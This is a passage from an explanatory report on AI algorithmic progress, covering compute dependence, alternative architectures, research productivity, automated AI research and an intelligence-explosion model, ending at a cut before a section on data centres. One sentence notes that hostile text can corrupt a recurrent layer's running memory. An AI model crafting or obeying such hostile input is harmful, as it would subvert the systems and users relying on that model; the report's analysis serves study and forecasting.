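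It also follows that progress in methods would slow if compute stopped growing. Using the earlier MIT figures, Forethought estimates that the total gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold with growing compute, but would have been only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of about 7, and almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also lists past progress's dependence on growing compute as a reason to doubt that AI systems could sustain an acceleration in their own development.

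Forethought points out that the argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, the past is a poor guide to what researchers will find at the next level, and the next discovery could be much larger than the last. Scale-dependent methods would also become easier to notice as compute grows, since by 2026 even a badly built transformer would have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin. But a method that will be far better at 10²⁵ FLOP may look useless at 10¹⁹, so a researcher limited to small runs has little reason to pursue it.

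For the same reason, large companies gain most from scale-dependent methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over ten years. If the next important method is scale-dependent, the companies with the largest data centres could use it at once, while a small competitor would gain little by copying it.

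Sanderson and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion about chip restrictions. They agree that the largest advances depended on compute, but expect other improvements to continue under a freeze. The changes they put in this second group improved their larger test model by a factor of 1.8, which suggests that progress would be slow but would continue.

Anthropic has disclosed that its pretraining kept improving in 2026 although most of its models were trained with at most ten times GPT-4's compute. This is evidence that improvement doesn't depend strongly on training compute. Better training text, unpublished methods or larger budgets for experiments could each explain the improvement, and Anthropic hasn't said how much each contributed.

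Progress through better text has a different limit. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same web crawl, and better selection from a fixed stock can only improve models so much. If large models do best with no filter, much of this gain may already be unavailable to the leading companies. Millidge thinks new data from experts can become the next source of progress but doubts that it leads all the way to general intelligence. Like Patel, he thinks the need to pay experts for each new skill suggests that models still learn poorly.

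### What the experiments leave out

A good objection to all of these inferences is that the experiments cover only a small part of what companies do. Neither group tested post-training, the source of many recent gains. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning with checkable rewards probably depends strongly on scale, since a model has to succeed sometimes before a reward can strengthen any behavior, but it knows of no experiment that settles the question.

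Both groups also used published recipes, and the MIT study stops at 2023. A company that had found a better architecture or optimiser would have good reason to keep it secret, so the leading companies' methods are probably better than the published ones. Even at small scale, progress may have been faster than in these experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, compared with Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold a year. Time is a looser measure than compute, because engineers can shorten a run without reducing the number of operations. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, for example, a faster implementation of attention cut training time by about a third but did not reduce the compute needed.

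The most important omission is probably synthetic data, which the leading companies use widely. Patel and Han did not test whether a developer can generate useful text without hurting the model. They have no particular reason to think the gains are limited, but if so, the main source of pretraining progress in their results would stall. If generated text works as well as new human text, the finite stock of web pages matters much less.

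## New methods that have been tried

Researchers have proposed replacements for several parts of the current recipe, and by the end of 2026 a few were in commercial models. A convincing trial of a new method compares it with a transformer tuned just as carefully, gives both the same compute and training text, and is large enough for the result to hold in a commercial model. Few trials meet all three conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the design of their leading models, so they may be using methods they haven't disclosed.

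### A running memory in place of full attention

Attention keeps a record of every earlier token and uses it at each step, so the record grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each token. Mamba and other *state-space models* work this way. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a configuration in which a layer of ordinary attention needs 512 megabytes of memory to read 32,000 tokens, while the paper's recurrent layer needs about one megabyte.

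Recurrent networks have a fixed-size memory that can't hold everything, so they are poor at copying or recalling exact passages. Developers therefore build *hybrids*, which mix many recurrent layers with a few attention layers. Olmo Hybrid, from the Allen Institute for AI, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

Its recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, stores information in a grid of numbers. Each new token produces a key that marks a place in the grid, a value to store there, and two numbers, α and β, between 0 and 1. The layer multiplies the whole grid by α, multiplies what it had stored under the key by 1 − 2β, and adds the new value. The old entry disappears when β is one half, and its sign flips when β is close to 1. Sign flips let the layer track a state that changes with every instruction, as in the problem of rearranging objects that a single pass of a transformer presumably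 can't solve for long lists.

In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that any network as easy to run in parallel as a transformer would share this weakness. They also helped build Olmo Hybrid, which can follow such states and trained slightly faster than the comparable transformer in early speed tests, so the trade-off is milder in practice than they had feared.

The comparison model was Olmo 3, the institute's own transformer, which has almost the same number of parameters (6.8 billion against 7.0 billion). Both trained on 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the same error on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer, which are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 times and 2 times. The hybrid mostly reused Olmo 3's settings, so any advantage from tuning probably went to the transformer.

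The later results are harder to interpret. After pretraining, the hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but slightly worse at code and general questions. It led in every main category after a further stage of training, but Merrill and colleagues had changed the data and the batch size for that stage. On a test of reading 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 70.9. Part of that lead comes from a newer technique for extending a model to long texts. When both used the older technique, the hybrid scored 76.9.

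By the usual formula, Olmo Hybrid's pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 40 to 160 times less than Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4. Companies have trained hybrids at a larger scale. Merrill and colleagues list models from NVIDIA (Nemotron-H), Alibaba (Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5) and Moonshot AI (Kimi Linear), with up to 9 billion active parameters and up to 36 trillion training tokens. Even a model with both of those maximums would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fifth of the lowest estimate for GPT-4.

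According to *CLASP* (2026), commercial hybrids match or beat pure transformers on standard benchmarks and cost much less to train and run, but have historically done worse on deep reasoning. NVIDIA's hybrid Nemotron-3 family is now among the best at multi-step tasks, but NVIDIA also used a mixture of experts and a lot of reinforcement learning, so the models' performance isn't due to the recurrent layers alone. Hostile text can also corrupt the recurrent layers' running memory, which gives attackers a new target.

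Hybrids have the best evidence of any method here, and it supports a gain of up to about twofold at moderate scale. That is similar to the gains Gundlach and colleagues measured from the larger refinements of the transformer. Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes adding up, and hybrids are closer to one of those changes than to an advance like the transformer itself.

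### Writing many words at once

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time and runs the whole network for each. A *diffusion* language model starts from a block of blanks and fills it in over several passes. Each pass can fill many positions, and each position can draw on the words after it as well as before it. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that by 2025, LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA 3 on a range of tasks, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion generated text five times faster than usual.

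Diffusion language models are also available commercially. The start-up Inception released Mercury 3 in October 2026. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model writes over 1,000 tokens a second, and that Inception claims it beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on tests Inception ran itself.

The main objection to diffusion language models has been the compute needed to train them. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reviews three studies that measured how much more compute a diffusion model needs to predict text as well as an ordinary one. The studies found 16, 20 and 23 times as much, for different kinds of diffusion. At its recent rate, training compute grows 16-fold in about two years. With a 16-fold gap and Chinchilla's scaling exponent, a diffusion model trained with the same compute as an ordinary one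 would have about one and a half times as much reducible error.

Later work disputes these figures. The same October 2026 paper claims to have lowered the factor of 16 substantially. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) took particular care over the learning rate and batch size, and found that diffusion models scale competitively with ordinary language models. It suggests that diffusion models could overtake them at very large scale, because the fitted curve has a lower irreducible loss. This extrapolation is weak because the irreducible loss is one of the hardest constants to estimate, as the refitting of Chinchilla showed, and a small error in it can create or remove a crossing point far beyond the data.

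Diffusion has a more promising advantage when text is scarce. One of the studies in the October review found that a diffusion model eventually overtakes an ordinary one when both train on the same text many times. This is likely because each pass hides different words, so the model has something new to predict. If developers run short of fresh text, a method that learns more from repetition could be worth the extra compute.

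It is less clear whether diffusion can make models more capable or only faster. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) leaves the question open but argues that speed can improve capability. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning both require generating many tokens, so a faster model can practise more in training and do more reasoning in the same time. A diffusion model can also improve an answer by making more passes over it, without writing more text. The paper compares diffusion with the transformer, which succeeded partly because it suited the chips of its time. The argument is sensible but is still a forecast. None of the leading developers has said that it uses diffusion for its strongest model.

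### Running the same layers several times

Looped transformers run some of their layers repeatedly before producing each token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. The idea dates back to the Universal Transformer of 2018.

Looping does not reduce computation, however. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) points out that running one block four times takes as much computation as running four different blocks once each. A looped network should therefore be compared with a deeper ordinary network, which has more parameters and can learn something different in each block. If a repeated pass were worth as much as a new block, the two networks would perform equally well, and the looped one would use less memory.

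Results on looping conflict because researchers hold different things fixed. *Parcae* (2026) fixed the size of its models, at 140 million or 370 million parameters, and found that the best use of extra compute was to increase loops and training text together. Adding loops after training also helped, but by less each time. These results matter most when a model has to fit on a small device. A company with a data centre can also make the model larger, and looping looks worse when size can vary. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compared models of equal depth while letting their size and training text vary, and found that more looping always made them worse.

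The same survey of results mentions one exception, a looped mixture-of-experts model whose compute savings grew with scale. Its developers used private data and a private design, so outsiders can't check the claim. Looping may work well with a mixture of experts, which stores many parameters but uses few per token, because looping uses the same parameters repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fits a single formula to model size, training text, looping and sparsity, in which the effect of looping is bounded and depends on how sparse the network is.

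Two companies released looped models in November 2026. One of these models, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini, runs 12 of its 24 layers three times and uses a small part of its 26 billion parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives it a score of 20, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, with about a fifth of the active parameters and, on a rough measure, 2.8 times less compute. Inkling wrote 38% more tokens, however. Most of the saving could come from its mixture of experts rather than the looping, because Qwen3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token. GPT-6 Luna scored higher than both, at 28, and cost $0.15 a task against Inkling's $0.59.

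Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports tests of a research version of the model whose number of loops can vary. When that model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, its time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a benchmark of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it used in training. Its scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve. These results make sense if looping adds thinking steps and parameters store facts. The comparison between one and three passes somewhat overstates the benefit of looping, because a model trained to loop is probably worse at one pass than a model built for one pass, and three passes also use more compute.

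The largest looped model is GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 750 billion parameters. Maier (2026) explains in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that Z.ai did not train it from scratch, because looped models trained that way had tended to fall behind ordinary ones on the same budget. Instead, Z.ai continued training its finished GLM-5 base model with 28 of the 78 layers running twice. At first the numbers inside the network grew with each pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike any they had learned to handle. Z.ai added a gate that controls how much of the update to keep for each token and pass. It also made the second pass reuse most of the first pass's record of earlier tokens, so that the record would not double in size.

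Z.ai published a controlled comparison only for a 30-billion-parameter version. The looped model had the same number of parameters as the ordinary one and used about 10% more training compute. It scored higher on all five tests, with 30.4 against 19.2 on a mathematics competition and 56.3 against 47.6 on hard science questions. On Chinchilla's curve, 10% more compute removes only about 1.5% of the reducible error, so the extra compute alone probably doesn't explain these gains. The looped model also wrote 2% to 15% fewer tokens, but if it loops the same share of its layers as the large model, it needs up to 36% more computation per token, so each answer would still take more computation.

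Z.ai also claims that the full model performs like one with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but it has published no benchmark scores for the full model. GLM-5.4 won 51% of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 23%, but Z.ai did not describe the tasks. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, asked both models for his usual test drawing, a pelican on a bicycle, and found the results similar in quality. One drawing is weak evidence, and Z.ai's claim will remain unconfirmed until outsiders can run the model themselves.

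The most surprising results for looping came from much smaller networks. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 27 million parameters, split between a fast module and a slow module that take turns refining an internal answer. Its developers reported about 40% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize then measured 32% on private puzzles and found that the two-speed design contributed little, while repeatedly refining a draft answer helped much more. The Tiny Recursive Model (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) dropped the hierarchy, kept the refinement and reported about 45% with 7 million parameters.

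Tiny looped networks solved puzzles better than many language models of the time that were thousands of times larger. But they learned one kind of puzzle at a time, from examples that their developers had multiplied by rotating and recolouring them, and they can't read or write. Looping can make up for a much smaller size on a narrow problem. Nobody has shown that the same network could learn language, and the commercial looped models are ordinary language models whose middle layers run repeatedly.

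### Learning during use

The methods so far leave a model's parameters fixed after training, but *Titans* (2024), by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google, adds a small memory network whose parameters keep changing while the model reads. The network's error in recalling the right content for each new piece of text serves as a measure of surprise. Surprising text changes the parameters a lot, while predictable text hardly changes them, and old entries slowly fade.

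*Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time* reported that models with a neural memory did better than transformers and recurrent networks, but its models had fewer than a billion parameters. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reconstruction, found that the memory helped consistently but that the whole system did not always beat established designs.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by treating a model as several learners inside one another, each updating at its own pace. The fast ones adapt to the current conversation and the slow ones store lasting knowledge, which should make the model less likely to lose old skills when it learns new ones. The tests again used small models.

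*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), a larger trial by a different group, used a model with 3 billion parameters that keeps training on the text it is reading. As texts grew longer, its predictions improved as much as those of a transformer with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster. Its initial training was slower because it had to learn a starting point from which later learning works well.

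All these trials measure how well a model uses a long text, which is different from learning a job over a year. They don't show whether updates made over months would accumulate into a skill or gradually damage the model. Such a model could also be harder to serve, because a company now runs one set of parameters for millions of users, and a model that learns from each user needs separate storage for each. No company is known to have built a leading model this way, so there is still no evidence at scale for the ability that Patel considers most important.

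### Predicting a description of the world

LeCun's alternative to language models is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. During training, part of a video is hidden from the model. One network turns the visible part into a list of numbers that describes it, another does the same for the hidden part, and a third tries to predict the second list from the first. The model doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. The networks could make the prediction perfect by giving every scene the same description, so the training has to prevent this.

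The largest well-documented test of JEPA is Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements in places it had never seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. VL-JEPA, the language variant from the same year, predicts a numerical representation of a text answer instead of its words. In a controlled comparison, it did better than a model that predicts words, though it had half as many trainable parameters. The tasks involved images and video, and nobody has published a trial of JEPA against a tuned language model on mathematics, software or general writing.

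JEPA changes what a network learns to predict, but both models use transformers, so someone who uses "current methods" to mean any transformer could count JEPA as a current method.

Investment has grown faster than this evidence. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) describes several other new companies that build "world models", a term with many meanings. Fei-Fei Li, founder of World Labs, divides them into renderers, which produce convincing images; simulators, which reproduce the physical structure of a scene; and planners, which predict what a robot should do. LeCun wants the last kind, since he defines a world model as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Progress in renderers, which Li considers the most commercially viable of the three, therefore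 gives little evidence about whether his proposal will work.

### Why small trials can pick the wrong method

Only hybrids have clearly beaten a well-tuned transformer at equal compute in a published trial of models with billions of parameters. Looping has been used in a far larger model, but the only evidence of its advantage at that size is the developer's own claim.

| Method | Largest trial with published details | Result against a transformer |
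|---|---|---|
| Hybrids | 7 billion parameters | Same results with 35% to 49% less compute |
| Diffusion | 8 billion parameters | Similar scores and faster writing, but costlier pretraining by a disputed factor |
| Looping | 30 billion parameters (750 billion without benchmark scores) | Better at equal size with 10% more compute, worse in a study of equal depth |
| Learning during use | 3 billion parameters | Equal use of long texts, and faster |
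| JEPA | 1 to 2 billion parameters | Better on images and video, untested on general text |

The missing large trials matter because the best method at one scale may not be the best at another. Suppose the reducible error of an established method falls as C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, and that of a new method falls as C^(−0.17). If the new method's reducible error is 20% higher in a trial at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the two methods are equal at about 10²² FLOP, and at 10²⁵ FLOP the new method does as well as the old one would with 2.5 times the compute. A researcher who could run only the small trial would have dropped the new method. If the exponents were swapped, a new method that beat the old one by the same margin in the small trial would do worse in every trial above about 10²² FLOP.

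Running several small trials and comparing the fitted scaling exponents can show which method scales better if the exponents differ enough. But fitted exponents are rarely reliable to within 0.02, which is slightly smaller than the difference Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and transformers.

*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* compared masked diffusion, which fills in blanks, with uniform diffusion, which starts from random words and corrects them. Uniform diffusion did worse in small models, but the gap shrank as models grew, probably because uniform diffusion makes fewer assumptions about how to write and so needs more capacity to learn. A laboratory choosing between them on a small test would have picked masked diffusion, which might have been the wrong choice for larger models.

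A large trial costs too much to run routinely. To switch architectures, companies also have to rebuild their software and give up years of experience with transformers, and Merrill and colleagues note that there is no consensus that even hybrids justify the expense and risk. Developers rarely publish failed trials, so outsiders can't tell whether nobody has tried a method at scale or several laboratories have tried it and abandoned it.

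Z.ai's conversion of GLM-5 suggests a cheaper way to try new methods. A company that can convert a finished transformer into the new kind of model pays for some additional training instead of a whole new run. Z.ai tested its loop this way at 1, 4, 30 and 750 billion parameters, but published figures for only one of those sizes. Conversion favours methods close enough to the transformer to inherit its parameters. A design that has to learn different things from the beginning, such as JEPA, still needs a full training run.

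## How productive AI research is, and whether AI speeds it up

Whether someone finds a better method depends partly on how much effort each advance takes and who supplies it. Economists have studied how much effort advances take in many industries, and since 2025 AI systems have begun to supply some of the effort in AI research.

### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, compares the speed of progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate took many more researchers over time. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, cite an economy-wide figure that research productivity, the rate of progress divided by research effort, halves about every 13 years.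 An economy then has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep advancing at the same speed.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. In their model, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on the amount of research and on how good the algorithms already are, since each improvement may make the next one harder to find. They collect estimates that leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Over roughly the same period, the training compute needed for a given result fell by about two-thirds a year. If the companies needed to triple their effort each year to keep up that rate, research productivity halved every seven or eight months. A company with 2,000 researchers would then need nearly 500,000 after five years to keep up the rate with people alone.

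This makes AI research look less productive than it is. By this measure, research productivity falls whenever effort grows faster than the rate of progress, and effort grew quickly because investors put so much money into AI. Each doubling of effort still came with roughly a doubling of efficiency, which is a good return. But effort can't triple every year for long, so progress will slow unless something other than people supplies more of the effort.

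### A narrower search

Extra researchers also help less if they all work on the same topics. Lu and colleagues studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's authors spread their attention across keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of it. It stayed roughly level until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years.

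They also found about 919,000 cases in which an author's main subfield changed between AI, systems and theory. In 54% of them, the author moved into AI. Up to 46% of the moves could have been out of AI, but AI gained more authors than it lost in every year. Peer reviewers' confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5 between 2017 and 2025. The sample includes most of its 45 conferences only from 2023 or later, so the changing mix of conferences may explain part of the fall.

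Lu and colleagues conclude from a count of nouns in papers that a big breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas its successor would have drawn on. They treat a noun as a living idea if it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer, but fell back both times. Each breakthrough also raised the level at which the number of living ideas seemed likely to settle, but the number later dropped below that level, and by more after the transformer than after AlexNet. They say the years since 2022 are too few for a definite claim about language models.

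These findings aren't evidence of a technical ceiling, because the study measures what researchers write about, not how well models perform. Models improved greatly in the same years that researchers' attention narrowed. Nouns are a loose proxy for ideas, since someone can describe a much better optimiser without using any new ones. Companies may also publish nothing about their best methods. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on a successful approach can be efficient.

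Their evidence is more relevant to what would happen after current methods reached their limits. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before they became the field's main approach. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to look for radically new methods once they reach such a limit. If Lu and colleagues are right, that search would begin with fewer half-developed alternatives and would probably take longer.

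### Returns to research

The *returns to research*, usually written r, measure how much efficiency a field gains from more effort. If doubling all the research effort spent so far doubles software efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

The value of r matters most if AI systems come to do all the research, because research progress then increases the amount of research that can be done. For example, an algorithm that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher lets a company run twice as many on the same chips. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than doubles efficiency again, and each doubling comes sooner than the last, whereas if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer even though the workforce keeps growing.

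*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its example starts from a recent pace at which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, and sets r at about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The table applies a slightly simplified version of the paper's formula to three values of r, and assumes that only diminishing returns hold research back.

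| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the ninth doubling | Time for nine doublings (a 512-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 24 months | about 9 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 4.5 months | about 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 0.76 times | 15 days | about 1.4 years |

Taken literally, the last row implies infinite efficiency after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible and that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

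The published estimates don't settle which row applies. Chan and colleagues take theirs from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gave central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two allow either outcome. The analysis measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which misses those who work on AI without publishing.

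The usual estimates of r may need two corrections, which nearly cancel. The estimates assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, but Ho writes in his review for Epoch AI that he now thinks tenfold is more likely. If the estimated growth in research effort stays the same, this would roughly double r. The estimates also attribute to research some gains that came from growing training compute. Forethought calculates that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven if compute had stayed fixed, which implies cutting r almost in half. Each correction is so uncertain that the true value of r could easily be on either side of 1.

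### What the companies measure

AI systems do not yet do all AI research, and most of what outsiders know about how much they do comes from the companies that build them. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the information these companies voluntarily release as patchy and the existing evidence as insufficient for forecasting how automation will progress.

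OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

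These figures measure activity, and an agent that runs for eight hours doesn't necessarily do a day's worth of useful work. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its measures of use. Over the latest six months that OpenAI examined, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. The agents help carry out research, but they do little to decide what to try, which is often the hardest part of finding a new method.

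According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, the share doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research and development would be at most 1.35 times as fast.

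The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review of that code became the constraint. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time.

There is better evidence that AI systems can do individual parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve 15 months later. Reproducing a paper needs no new idea, so a test of judgement is more relevant to discovery. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic test that compared models' research decisions with people's. Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases in April 2026, compared with 50%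 for models from 2025.

The companies' estimates of the total speed-up rely heavily on asking their own staff. Anthropic's staff said in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, warns that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. A 2025 METR experiment found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

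Anthropic also estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up staff about fivefold would be enough. On either estimate, even a true fourfold gain would not have doubled the pace. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thinks that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

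### Whether the help can sustain itself

A speed-up matters much more if each better model makes the next one easier to build. Cunningham and colleagues looked for the point at which AI systems would keep speeding up their own progress without more people or compute.

They take r to be 1, because efficiency and effort both grew about threefold a year. If a company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, its next model should score about 4.5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the same training compute. For progress to accelerate, that model has to more than double the company's research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort for each point.

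The observed gain is smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave no help at the start of that period and made staff four times as productive by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points multiplies effort by about 1.5, which isn't enough to accelerate progress without more people or chips.

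The conclusion depends heavily on r. At 1.9, the highest of the central estimates above, the threshold falls to about 8% a point, and the observed gain would already pass it. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain gives only about 4% a point. Staff are also only one input to research, alongside experiments. The current loop is therefore probably too weak, but the gain per point has been rising. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

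Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce the kind of discovery that overcomes the limits of current methods. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as software that runs a model faster, and less with new architectures. The easily checked improvements can also run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast, however many AI engineers work on it. Progress could therefore come in a burst that ends when only problems that AI doesn't help with remain. But they also allow that a system that only optimises benchmarks might find a way to learn from far less data.

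### Experiments need compute

Human and automated researchers both need the same scarce chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments and other training. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Suppose that testing a new architecture properly takes 1% of the compute of a full training run, and that a company sets aside nine full runs' worth for tests. It can test 900 ideas, whether it has a thousand researchers or millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips for running models could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (range 2 million to 200 million), if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than present ones. Most of those researchers would be competing for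 the same 900 tests. They could choose the tests more carefully, but each additional researcher would soon add very little.

A more efficient algorithm doesn't remove this limit by itself, because it cuts the compute needed for the full run and for the tests by the same proportion. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't think anyone has shown that tests must grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. Better training data may also need less large-scale testing than a new architecture, so a chip shortage might slow data work less.

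OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more work than their chips could run. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on the company's most capable models. Over the following week, compute for those models fell by a further 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, though the replacement work may have been less valuable. AI systems that do research also need chips to run, and the share of OpenAI's research compute used by its own coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

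Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that a large run can last three months or more, while the ninth doubling in the table's last row would take 15 days. A company can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving one model through post-training. But a new architecture usually has to be trained from scratch, so progress from architectures would be the hardest to keep on that schedule.

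## What compute, power and data allow

The supply of chips limits both experiments and training runs. Current methods need chips, electricity, money, time and text, and a shortage of any one of these sets a practical limit on them. A new method might need far less of all five, and could then run on existing machines.

### What Epoch AI projected in 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, based on combined estimates for four possible constraints. For each constraint, it worked out how much a single developer could obtain and how large a run that would allow.

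| Constraint | Supply projected for 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

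Epoch AI uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Latency, the delay while data passes through the network's layers and between chips, limits how short a training run can be, because a run takes at least the time for one batch of text multiplied by the number of batches. Making the batches larger stops helping beyond a certain size.

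Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s and needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed for the larger run by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

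### Data centres in late 2026

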